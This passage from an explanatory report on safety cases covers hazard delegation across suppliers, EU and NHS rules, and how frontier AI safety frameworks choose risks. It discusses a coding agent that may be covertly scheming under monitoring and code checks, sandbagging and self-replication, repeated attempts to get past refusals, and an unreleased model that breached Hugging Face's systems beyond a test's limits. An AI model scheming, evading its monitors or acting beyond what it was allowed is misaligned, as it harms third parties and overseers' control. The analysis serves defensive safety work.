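As with misuse, the test is whether an attack is foreseeable, so engineers cannot dismiss one merely because they have no figure for how often it happens. The makers of a robot connected to a hospital network would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee an intrusion. But the follow-up analysis is only recommended, and a team that decides too quickly that an attack is unforeseeable may never do it.

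Carmakers pair ISO 26262, which covers faults, with ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard published in 2021. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the UK Department for Transport commissioned, treats both subjects as essential to the safety of low-speed automated vehicles. It adds a third subject, the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. The report also relies on United Nations Regulation 155, which makes vehicle cybersecurity legally required in countries that apply it.

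Engineers cannot simply transfer ratings between ISO 26262 and the cybersecurity standard. ISO 26262 gives a fault a lower rating if it is dangerous only in rare situations or if most drivers could control it. An attacker can wait for such a situation, or cause a second fault that prevents the driver from reacting. The cybersecurity standard therefore considers both how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do.

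HORIBA MIRA's advice on wireless signals shows how the two kinds of analysis can overlap. Navigation data or messages from an operations centre can be lost or corrupted, accidentally or deliberately, and an engineer can test for a lost signal without knowing who or what caused the loss. A vehicle that uses these signals should remain safe in either case, and designers should be cautious about letting remote inputs control its motion directly.

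### Separate arguments that depend on each other

Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud use the term "security-informed safety" for an approach that considers how attacks could undermine a safety case. The team writing the robot's safety case could ask of each claim whether it would still hold if someone were trying to make it false. The claim that the brakes fail independently would not hold, and the claim that the robot runs the tested software would hold only if something prevented an intruder from replacing that software.

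Merging safety and security into a single case would make the intruder harder to overlook, but it has practical drawbacks. Brake tests may remain valid for years, while a newly discovered software flaw can invalidate a security argument immediately. The hospital's managers need to read the safety case, but the makers may have good reasons to limit who sees the details of their defences. Few reviewers are experts in both subjects.

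Separate safety and security cases can work if each states which claims it relies on the other to support. The robot's safety case might depend on the claim that only the makers can change the braking software. The security case would then have to support that claim with evidence, and the security team would have to tell the safety team as soon as it was no longer true. A note that "security is covered elsewhere" provides neither the evidence nor the warning. If the security team was mainly protecting patient records, neither case covers an attack on the brakes.

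The teams also need to resolve conflicts. Security staff might want a password on every control, but a nurse can't type one in the 1.6 seconds she has to stop the robot. They might also want to install an urgent update while a ward is waiting for medicines. Someone with authority over both teams should make these decisions, because either team could strengthen its own case by weakening the other's.

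### Stating which attacker an AI safety case covers

AI developers also rely on safeguards against deliberate misuse. Suppose a chatbot refuses 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests in a test. Someone who makes one such request has a 0.1% chance of success, but someone who makes 1,000 different requests has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The chance could be higher if they learn from each refusal.

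The developer can reduce the attacker's chance of success by limiting his attempts. If it reliably stops him after 20, his chance falls to about 2% on the same assumptions. The claim that the chatbot resists misuse therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, which a safety case omits if it gives only the refusal rate.

A developer could describe the attacker much as NRC describes the threat a nuclear plant must resist. An invented example might look like this.

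| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Uses the public service, with no access to the developer's internal systems |
| Skill | Has expert knowledge of AI, but no inside knowledge of the safeguards |
| Effort | Works for up to 200 hours, with at most 20 attempts before suspension |
| Aim | Wants help to cause serious physical harm |
| Attackers outside the claim | Employees, thieves who copy the model, and foreign intelligence services |

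The tests then have to match the description. If the testers spend only 20 hours each, the results don't support a claim about someone who spends 200. The developer also can't define an "unskilled attacker" as one who fails to defeat the safeguards, because that would be circular.

Even good tests can go out of date quickly, because once an expert finds a weakness and shares it, people with far less skill may be able to use it the next day. The developer should therefore decide in advance what new information would suspend the claim, and who can restrict the service while staff investigate. The developer can keep the details of a weakness secret from the public and still show them to an independent reviewer.

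No developer can promise to resist every attacker, so some attackers will remain outside the claim. A small company could reasonably conclude that it can't keep a foreign intelligence service out of its computers. But the exclusion for nuclear plants was written by a government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and federal agencies have agreed to protect the airspace above the plants. A company that writes the same exclusion for itself still has to find out whether any government has agreed to defend it and, if none has, consider what thieves could do with the model.

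## Passing hazards to suppliers, customers and deployers

A company delegates a hazard when its safety case assumes that somebody else controls the hazard, as when it relies on its government to keep foreign spies out. Delegation is often sensible. For example, the hospital robot rides in lifts, and the lift company knows far more about doors and cables than the robot's makers do.

Two safety cases can each pass the same hazard to the other. Suppose the makers of a hospital robot assume that lift doors reopen when something is in the way. The lift company designed its door sensor to detect people, so it assumes that vehicles stay clear of closing doors. Both arguments are valid, but the doors can close on the robot and tip its load onto a nurse.

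Delegation works if the party that receives the hazard knows about it, accepts it, can control it and reports back when the control fails. MOD's 2007 template covers acceptance by asking the project to confirm that all other stakeholders "have acknowledged their safety responsibilities". But the lift company could sign an acknowledgement without changing its sensor, and the robot's makers wouldn't find out unless they asked for a test or heard about jammed doors.

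### Parts designed for an unknown car

A microcontroller maker sells the same chip to many customers and may not know whether it will end up in a brake or a window motor. ISO 26262 allows the company to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, explains how this works for software. The supplier guesses which safety requirements a future system will place on the part and develops the part to meet them. It records these requirements in a safety manual, along with its assumptions of use, the conditions the customer must meet for the supplier's safety claim to hold.

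The customer then has work to do:

1. Check that the supplier's assumed safety requirements match those of the actual system.
2. Check that the system meets the assumptions of use.
3. If either check fails, add safety measures or choose another part.
4. Find another way to meet any safety requirements that the part does not cover.
5. Follow the safety manual, and justify any departure from it.

Suppose the robot's makers buy a motor controller. The supplier assumes in the manual that a separate relay will cut the power if the controller stops responding, but the robot has no such relay. Even an excellent safety case from the supplier doesn't apply to this robot until the makers fit a relay or find another way to cut the power.

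ZVEI warns that customers can easily overlook this work. *Safety Element out of Context*, a paper on using the method in car supply chains, adds that dividing requirements by assumption is inherently ambiguous, which makes responsibility hard to allocate. A supplier could also pass the whole hazard to the customer by writing a condition that nobody can meet, such as "the customer shall ensure that the controller never receives incorrect data".

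A general-purpose part often includes functions that a particular customer doesn't need. ZVEI expects the customer to make sure its software never uses them, for example by monitoring which parts of the program run. This is much harder with a general-purpose AI model. A hospital can't list everything a language model can do and switch off what it doesn't need, because users reach all of it through the same text box.

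### Contracts between safety cases

Engineers on large projects often divide a safety case into modules written by different teams or companies. Each module states what it guarantees and what it assumes. A contract between modules records which guarantee in one supports which assumption in another. GSN has symbols for this, including an "away goal", which refers to a claim that another module supports.

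A contract for the robot and the lift might look like this.

| The robot's case assumes | The lift's case guarantees | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| The lift stops within 10 mm of floor level | It does, if the hospital has it serviced every three months | Only if the hospital agrees to the servicing |
| The lift never moves with its doors open | It never does | Yes |
| The doors reopen if the robot is in the way | They reopen for anything taller than 60 cm | No, because the robot is 50 cm tall |

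Anyone who fills in this table will find the door problem before a nurse encounters it. If the lift company later changes the stopping tolerance to 20 mm, the makers can use the contract to see which of their assumptions has failed, without rereading the whole case.

A contract can protect only the properties that someone thought to include. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses connected AI systems from four vendors. One system scores each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients. The vendor of the scoring system then recalibrates the score on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people.

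Suppose the update moves 80 patients a month out of the high-risk group. All 80 now get looser alarms, although nobody has changed the alarm system or tested its thresholds with the new scores. The update would not breach a contract that promised only "a risk score from 0 to 100". To catch the problem, the contract would also have to specify how the vendor calculates the score or require the vendor to announce changes.

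### Makers and hospitals in England

England has two standards for delegating hazards in health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

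NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that the manufacturer and the hospital must each carry out a risk assessment. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires the manufacturer to supply a safety case report and a hazard log, and its documents must be good enough for the hospital to make its own informed assessment.

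For the sepsis alert, the company would list readings entered late as a hazard in its hazard log and send the log to the hospital. Someone at the hospital would then have to assess whether its nurses enter readings on time before staff start using the alert. That requirement makes this approach better than a clause in a sales contract.

NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but they found that the standards lacked material on AI governance, interactions between complex systems and collaboration across organisations. These are the subjects that matter most when a hospital's software depends on a model from another company. The groups also consistently judged the means of checking and enforcing compliance insufficient.

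In its guidance, the NHS tells developers that they are legally required to comply with the standards, but health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 would allow future versions to bind both care organisations and IT suppliers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it finalises the revision.

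### Carve-outs in audit reports

Auditors have a similar problem with companies that rely on subcontractors. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and availability. Suppose the sepsis company rents its servers from a cloud provider. With the "inclusive" method, the auditor also examines the provider's relevant controls. With the "carve-out" method, the report describes what the provider does for the company but leaves out the provider's controls, so a hospital that wants to know about them has to get the provider's own report.

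A SOC 2 report also lists any controls that the company needs its customers to operate. For example, the hospital may have to tell the company when a nurse leaves so that the company can close her account. The auditor doesn't test whether customers operate these controls. A favourable opinion therefore means that the company's controls work if its subcontractors and customers operate theirs.

SOC 2 doesn't assess harm to patients, but safety engineers could copy its lists. If the report lists 15 controls for customers to operate and the hospital operates 12, the hospital can see which three are missing. The carve-out also leaves the company with some responsibility, because the report still covers how the company monitors the cloud provider. None of this helps if a hospital manager reads only the auditor's opinion.

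### When a customer becomes the provider

The European Union's AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for most of its compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a customer takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that didn't have one, such as by turning a general chat assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants.

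The assistant's original supplier is then no longer the provider of that system, but it normally has to help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the supplier must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

Suppliers can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change their system into a high-risk one. A customer can still build the ranking tool, but then becomes responsible for it without any right under this rule to the supplier's documents. The supplier has a reasonable argument for the exclusion, since it may have a million customers and may never have tested the assistant for recruitment. But job applicants could be worse off than if the supplier had said nothing, because the customer may know less about how the tool fails.

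Another paragraph of Article 25 may fill part of this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its components on the information, access and help they will give. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models. The amended paragraph now explicitly mentions AI models.

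This paragraph contains no opt-out for suppliers who forbid high-risk use. Schnurr points out that it is therefore unclear whether such a supplier must still cooperate when its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. Schnurr wrote before the Omnibus became law, but the amended text is still unclear on this point.

Companies that modify a system also have no apparent duty under the Act to tell the original supplier, according to Schnurr (2026) in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. A written agreement may be impractical too. Schnurr gives the example of a company that reaches a model through a cloud host and has no contract with the model's developer. An AI agent may even call a web service whose owner doesn't know that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

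These rules are among the postponed duties for high-risk systems. But developers of general-purpose models already have a separate duty to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems, as the Commission explains in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### The one-third compute test

Companies often fine-tune models by training them further on their own data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address whether this makes them model providers too. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it does only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

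Few companies will come close. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A medical software company fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the company uses

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is less than a 150,000th of the threshold. If a company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a fixed figure instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risks.

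The test spares small companies from documenting a model they didn't build. But it measures how much training they did, and a little training can change a model's behaviour in important ways. If a company fine-tunes a model only on short clinic letters, the model might become worse at handling long patient records. The company would have no duty as a model provider to check for this, although it would still need a written agreement with any customer that used its model in a high-risk system.

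A developer can also exclude use in the EU. Under the guidelines, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises them, if the developer has explicitly ruled out EU use and another company builds the model into a system sold there, that company becomes the model's provider and formally takes on the provider's duties. But if the developer refuses to help, the company may be unable to describe how the model was trained, and its best option may be to use a different model.

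### RobotCorp and the model as supplied

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried writing a safety case from the customer's side. The fictional customer, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories, and wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team focused on scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims that RobotCorp did not intend.

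The team considered using Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming as a component of RobotCorp's case. But it covered deployment inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp doesn't get when it buys the model. It also concerned severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Reviewers had raised objections that nobody had resolved.

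RobotCorp therefore assures only its own configuration of the agent, including the permissions and monitoring around it. It treats the base model "as supplied" as part of the environment. To compensate, it assumes that the agent may be scheming and relies on code checks and physical limits built into the robots. If the model version changes, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp has validated it again. RobotCorp can enforce this restriction without Google's help, as long as it learns of the change.

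The case also delegates hazards to other safety cases. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, which it divides as follows.

| Cause of harm | Maximum probability | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious people | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

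The project did not cover the separate cases, which account for three-quarters of the permitted risk, so even a perfect argument about scheming would leave most of the top claim unsupported. This omission is acceptable because the project was a 12-week trial of a method and the case was meant only to support a decision to fund more work. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out misuse might be a serious error in a real project.

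Dividing the risk this way could also create a gap like the one at the lift doors. The case assigns each accident to its dominant cause, but the team had not tested this rule on accidents with several causes. If an outsider tricks the agent into making a mistake, the misuse case and the mistakes case could both omit the resulting accident, each on the assumption that the other covers it.

Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply component safety cases, with assumptions of use, known failure modes and test results tied to a particular version. That would give customers much of what a car-parts supplier puts in a safety manual. But Barrett and colleagues expect that developers of the most capable models will soon be unable to argue that their models cannot cause harm. A component case for such a model might then consist largely of conditions for the customer, and meeting those conditions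 is most of the work, as RobotCorp's case shows.

### How a missed allergy loses its owner

Suppose four organisations contribute to a tool that summarises patients' records for doctors. The model developer knows that its model tends to omit details from documents longer than 50 pages, and warns customers about this in its documentation. A second company fine-tunes the model on clinic letters of up to five pages. It reports 98% accuracy on letters and drops the warning because none of its letters is that long.

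An integrator then connects the model to a hospital's record system and sends it whole records, some of them 200 pages long. The integrator's hazard log lists "summary omits an allergy" and gives the treatment as "doctors check each summary against the record". The hospital accepts this condition in its contract, but it bought the tool because its doctors have five minutes per patient and can't read 200 pages.

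| Organisation | Does it know about the hazard? | Has it accepted responsibility? | Can it reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes | No, it tells customers to check long summaries | Yes, by improving the model |
| Fine-tuner | Yes, from the developer's warning | No, it considers only short letters | Yes, by training on long records |
| Integrator | Only that omissions are possible | No, it relies on the hospital's doctors | Yes, by copying the allergy list into every summary |
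| Hospital | Only that doctors should check summaries | Yes, in its contract | Hardly, because doctors have no time |

No organisation has a full "yes" in every column. The developer had already tried to pass the hazard on, but the fine-tuner dropped the warning. The integrator had the easiest remedy, since hospital systems often store allergies in a separate field that the tool could copy unchanged. But the integrator had seen only the 98% figure, so it had no reason to prioritise this.

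If the hospital produces 1,000 summaries a week, 30% of them from long records, and 10% of those patients have a serious drug allergy, the tool has to report 30 such allergies a week. If it omits 2% of them, about 31 patients a year will have a summary that could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug.

The existing rules would help only partly. In England, DCB0160 would require the hospital to assess the risk, but the hospital would start from a hazard log that doesn't mention long records. In the EU, if the tool counted as high-risk, the integrator and the fine-tuner would need a written agreement. This could require the fine-tuner to disclose the base model's known failures, but only if the integrator thought to include that. A simpler safeguard would be for each company to pass on every condition it received and add its own, much as MOD tells its projects never to delete a hazard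 from the log.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. They can also publish assumptions of use, but they often don't know who is using the model. They can't ask unknown users to accept a hazard or check that those users can control it, and they may never hear about failures.

They also can't correct every copy. If the developer in the allergy example hosts the model itself, it can fix the problem for all its customers at once. If 5,000 organisations run their own copies and 60% of them install the corrected version, 2,000 still have the faulty one.

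Under Article 25 of the AI Act, suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need a written agreement with integrators, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-source model can't realistically sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know is using the model. The Act also exempts developers of open-source models from preparing documentation for integrators, unless the model poses systemic risks. An integrator may therefore have a right to an agreement but no documentation to base it on.

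Open weights do help a careful integrator. The company can keep the same version for years, so an unannounced update can't invalidate its alarm thresholds, and it can test or retrain the model as much as it likes. It may therefore control the allergy hazard better than a customer who can use the model only through someone else's servers.

A developer can't delegate a hazard to the user who is its source. Suppose the developer publishes a filter alongside the weights to block requests for help with weapons. Someone who wants that help can run the model without the filter, even if the licence forbids it, so the safety case can't count the filter or the licence as protection against this person. It has to show that the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the filter and fine-tunes the model to comply.

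## Which risks frontier AI safety frameworks leave out

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its most capable models. In it, the company decides which risks to consider for all of those models. If the company leaves a risk out, the framework doesn't require its staff to test for that risk, set a limit on it or address it in a particular model's safety case.

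Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The report covers eight risks of general-purpose AI: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, manipulation, criminal use of AI-generated content, unreliability, effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy. Company frameworks typically cover only some of the first four.

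Bengio and colleagues also left some subjects out of their report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It lists the omitted subjects and refers readers to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel, though readers still have to check that the panel covers those subjects.

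### How companies choose which risks to include

The simplest way to limit which risks a framework covers is to list domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company can also set a minimum severity or apply further tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five tests, based partly on Meta's framework.

| Test | What a risk needs | What the test could remove |
|---|---|---|
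| Plausible | An identifiable way for frontier AI to cause severe harm | Dangers that nobody has yet explained step by step |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for harm | Dangers that researchers don't yet know how to test for |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A type of fraud that could cost at most $20 billion |
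| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Attacks that were already just as cheap and easy |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy | A gradual loss of jobs that governments could still reverse |

A risk has to pass all five tests before OpenAI makes the capability behind it a "Tracked Category". OpenAI then measures that capability before each relevant release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. The 2025 framework has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research).

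OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is reasonable, because a team preparing for catastrophes shouldn't spend most of its time on minor harms. But large harms can also build up slowly. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If talking to chatbots contributed to one extra death a year for every 500,000 of these users, that would be 1,400 deaths a year. A company could still decide that the risk fails the last test, because the deaths are spread over time and developers can correct the chatbots.

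The "net new" test also depends on what a company compares its model with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new model doesn't change the comparison. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could argue that its model wasn't unique, and a rule like Meta's would apply to neither.

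### SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised them at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers work, or worked, at SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

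Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| What they scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole framework | From 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18% |
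| Identifying risks | From 7% to 32% (OpenAI), with a median of 16% |
| Covering known risks | OpenAI scored highest with 63%, then Google DeepMind with 43% |
| Explaining why some risks are left out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% |
| Looking for unknown kinds of risk | Nobody scored above 10%, and nine companies scored 0% |

Nine of the 12 companies monitor between two and four domains, and most don't explain their choice. This would matter less if they had a way to find risks they had missed. In its first framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete and committed to a team effort to identify new categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI has since dropped this commitment.

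The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company might do more or less than that. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. The study also checks whether a framework includes a process, without judging whether the process is any good.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall with 24%. G42 is also one of only three companies that scored above 10% for explaining exclusions. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role and publish quotations and reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's. They also describe their criteria as aspirational, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company manages 18% of its risks.

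### Risks that are hard to measure

Cohere explained why it left out nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk that AI systems act autonomously or copy themselves. Stelling and colleagues quote its view that studies of how likely these risks are to cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere added that the studies often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen or well-developed methods for testing it.

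Cohere dropped these risks because the estimates are poor. That is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Nuclear engineers who drop a rare event have at least estimated its frequency and compared the estimate with a cutoff. Cohere could have made a stronger argument with tests showing, for example, that its own models fail at the early steps of copying themselves to another computer.

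OpenAI also considers some of these risks too poorly understood to track, but it keeps them on a second list of "Research Categories". The list includes nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety test). OpenAI commits to developing ways to measure these capabilities and reviewing the findings periodically, which is better than rejecting the risks outright because someone has to look at them again.

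Two of OpenAI's reasons for not tracking nuclear weapons as a risk are that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. A company can't fully test whether its model knows secrets that the company isn't allowed to see, so a government has to do that testing. OpenAI said only that it would engage with American national security officials, and it didn't name an agency that had accepted the task.

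Stelling and colleagues object that OpenAI doesn't explain why the categories it excludes fail its five tests. This is a little unfair in the case of nuclear weapons, since OpenAI explains why outsiders can't measure that risk properly, but the objection is stronger for persuasion.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

Persuasion was a tracked category in OpenAI's first framework. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and gave three reasons: many of the problems need society-wide solutions, other policies address them, and persuasion doesn't meet the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm but didn't explain why persuasion could never cause harm that severe.

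Persuasion may be left out partly because this definition measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. Someone who used AI to steal an election might kill nobody and cause little measurable economic damage. But persuasion can also contribute to physical harm, for example if a model talks an engineer into disabling a safety system. OpenAI partly recognises this, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes the ability to manipulate people as part of an attack.

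OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The table compares these measures with what the 2025 framework requires for other capabilities.

| Question | Cybersecurity (tracked) | Long-range autonomy (research) | Persuasion (other policies) |
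|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework require a measurement before each relevant release? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it set a level of capability that triggers safeguards? | Yes | No | No |
| What else does OpenAI promise? | Better policies and tools for defence | Research into threats and tests | Rules on political use, research, and investigations of misuse |

The rules on political use would not cover a fraudster who persuades pensioners to hand over their savings. An investigation might catch him, but only after OpenAI notices what he is doing. The other policies cover only part of the risk from persuasion. They also lack what made the framework useful, a commitment to measure a capability before release and act if it is too high.

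Experts disagreed about the new framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised its clearer categories and its emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion but argued that it could not cope with the most extreme level of persuasion in OpenAI's first framework. He also wanted companies to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. He is right that a company can leave ordinary propaganda to other policies and still test for extreme abilities.

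### What OpenAI included to meet the law

Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework that includes manipulation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to OpenAI (2026), the earlier framework remains in force and sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

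| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Manipulation | Left to other policies | Included, but with no levels of capability |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research category | Included, but absent from the descriptions of the levels |
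| Loss of control | Tracks self-improvement and researches the rest | Included, with levels that are mostly provisional |

The financial threshold in the newer framework is at least 100 times lower than in the older one. A cyberattack that killed 500 people and cost $20 billion would count as severe only under the newer framework. The 1,400 deaths linked to chatbots still wouldn't count as severe under the newer framework, because they don't come from a single incident.

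Although manipulation is now on the list, OpenAI is still working out how to assess it. For the other three domains, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better remedy for manipulation than testing beforehand. That is plausible for a propaganda campaign, because a thousand messages may each look harmless until an investigator sees that they come from the same people. But OpenAI could still test a model's persuasiveness before release and use the result to decide how much monitoring the model needs.

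The laws also affect how much companies promise. Stelling and colleagues explain that California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them or to word them vaguely. Setting a legal minimum for the risks a framework must cover would limit this.

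### Risks on the list with weaker limits

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is the only one of the 12 frameworks in SaferAI's study to cover all four domains that SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. It also considers whether a model could use its reasoning to evade human control.

But version 3.0 also made some of Google DeepMind's thresholds less precise. In version 2.0, the threshold for automated research gave the example of doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers instead to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model that doubled the rate would have met the old example, but managers now have to decide whether doubling is substantial. Stelling and colleagues found similar changes in the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

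Version 3.0 also lets Google DeepMind consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much it would add to the risk from competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their rivals ignore the same risks. That concern is real, but if every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards together. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by limiting how OpenAI may respond when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

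Stelling and colleagues warn that a vaguer text doesn't prove weaker practice, since a company may have learned that its old thresholds were badly chosen. A company can help readers judge this by explaining its changes. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic was for version 2.2, so it doesn't apply to the current policy.

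Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work and rules for Risk Reports, including their scope and contents. Readers may therefore need to read these reports as well as the policy to learn which risks Anthropic has considered for its models.

### Harm from models that nobody has released

OpenAI's 2025 framework also limits when safeguards apply. If a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must have security controls during development, but it can generally leave safeguards against misuse until it releases the model outside the company. Only the next level, "Critical", requires safeguards against all the associated risks during development. Waiting until release makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, but a model can also do harm during testing.

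That happened in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say that this gap caused the breach, but it has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

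The breach came nowhere near causing thousands of deaths, so the framework was arguably never meant to prevent it. It is still a useful near miss because a model acted beyond the limits of a test, which is close to the autonomy and undermining of safeguards that OpenAI had classed as subjects for research.

OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But it was still using that version on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

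As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. It has said the new version will bring together safeguards for training and deployment and take more account of the environments in which models operate. Its August announcement doesn't mention persuasion.

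## Scope and assumptions in safety cases for frontier AI models

A company can keep a risk in its frontier safety framework and still leave it out of a particular model's safety case, for example by limiting the case to use by the company's own staff.

### What developers should state

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described what such a case should contain. They wanted developers to state three things about its scope:

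- The system and its deployment, including how the developer trained the model, what safeguards it has, and whether people can download it or only use it through the developer's servers.
- The changes that the case allows, such as further training or wider access, and the changes that require a new case.
- Any other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists attack, or an excluded use such as medical diagnosis.

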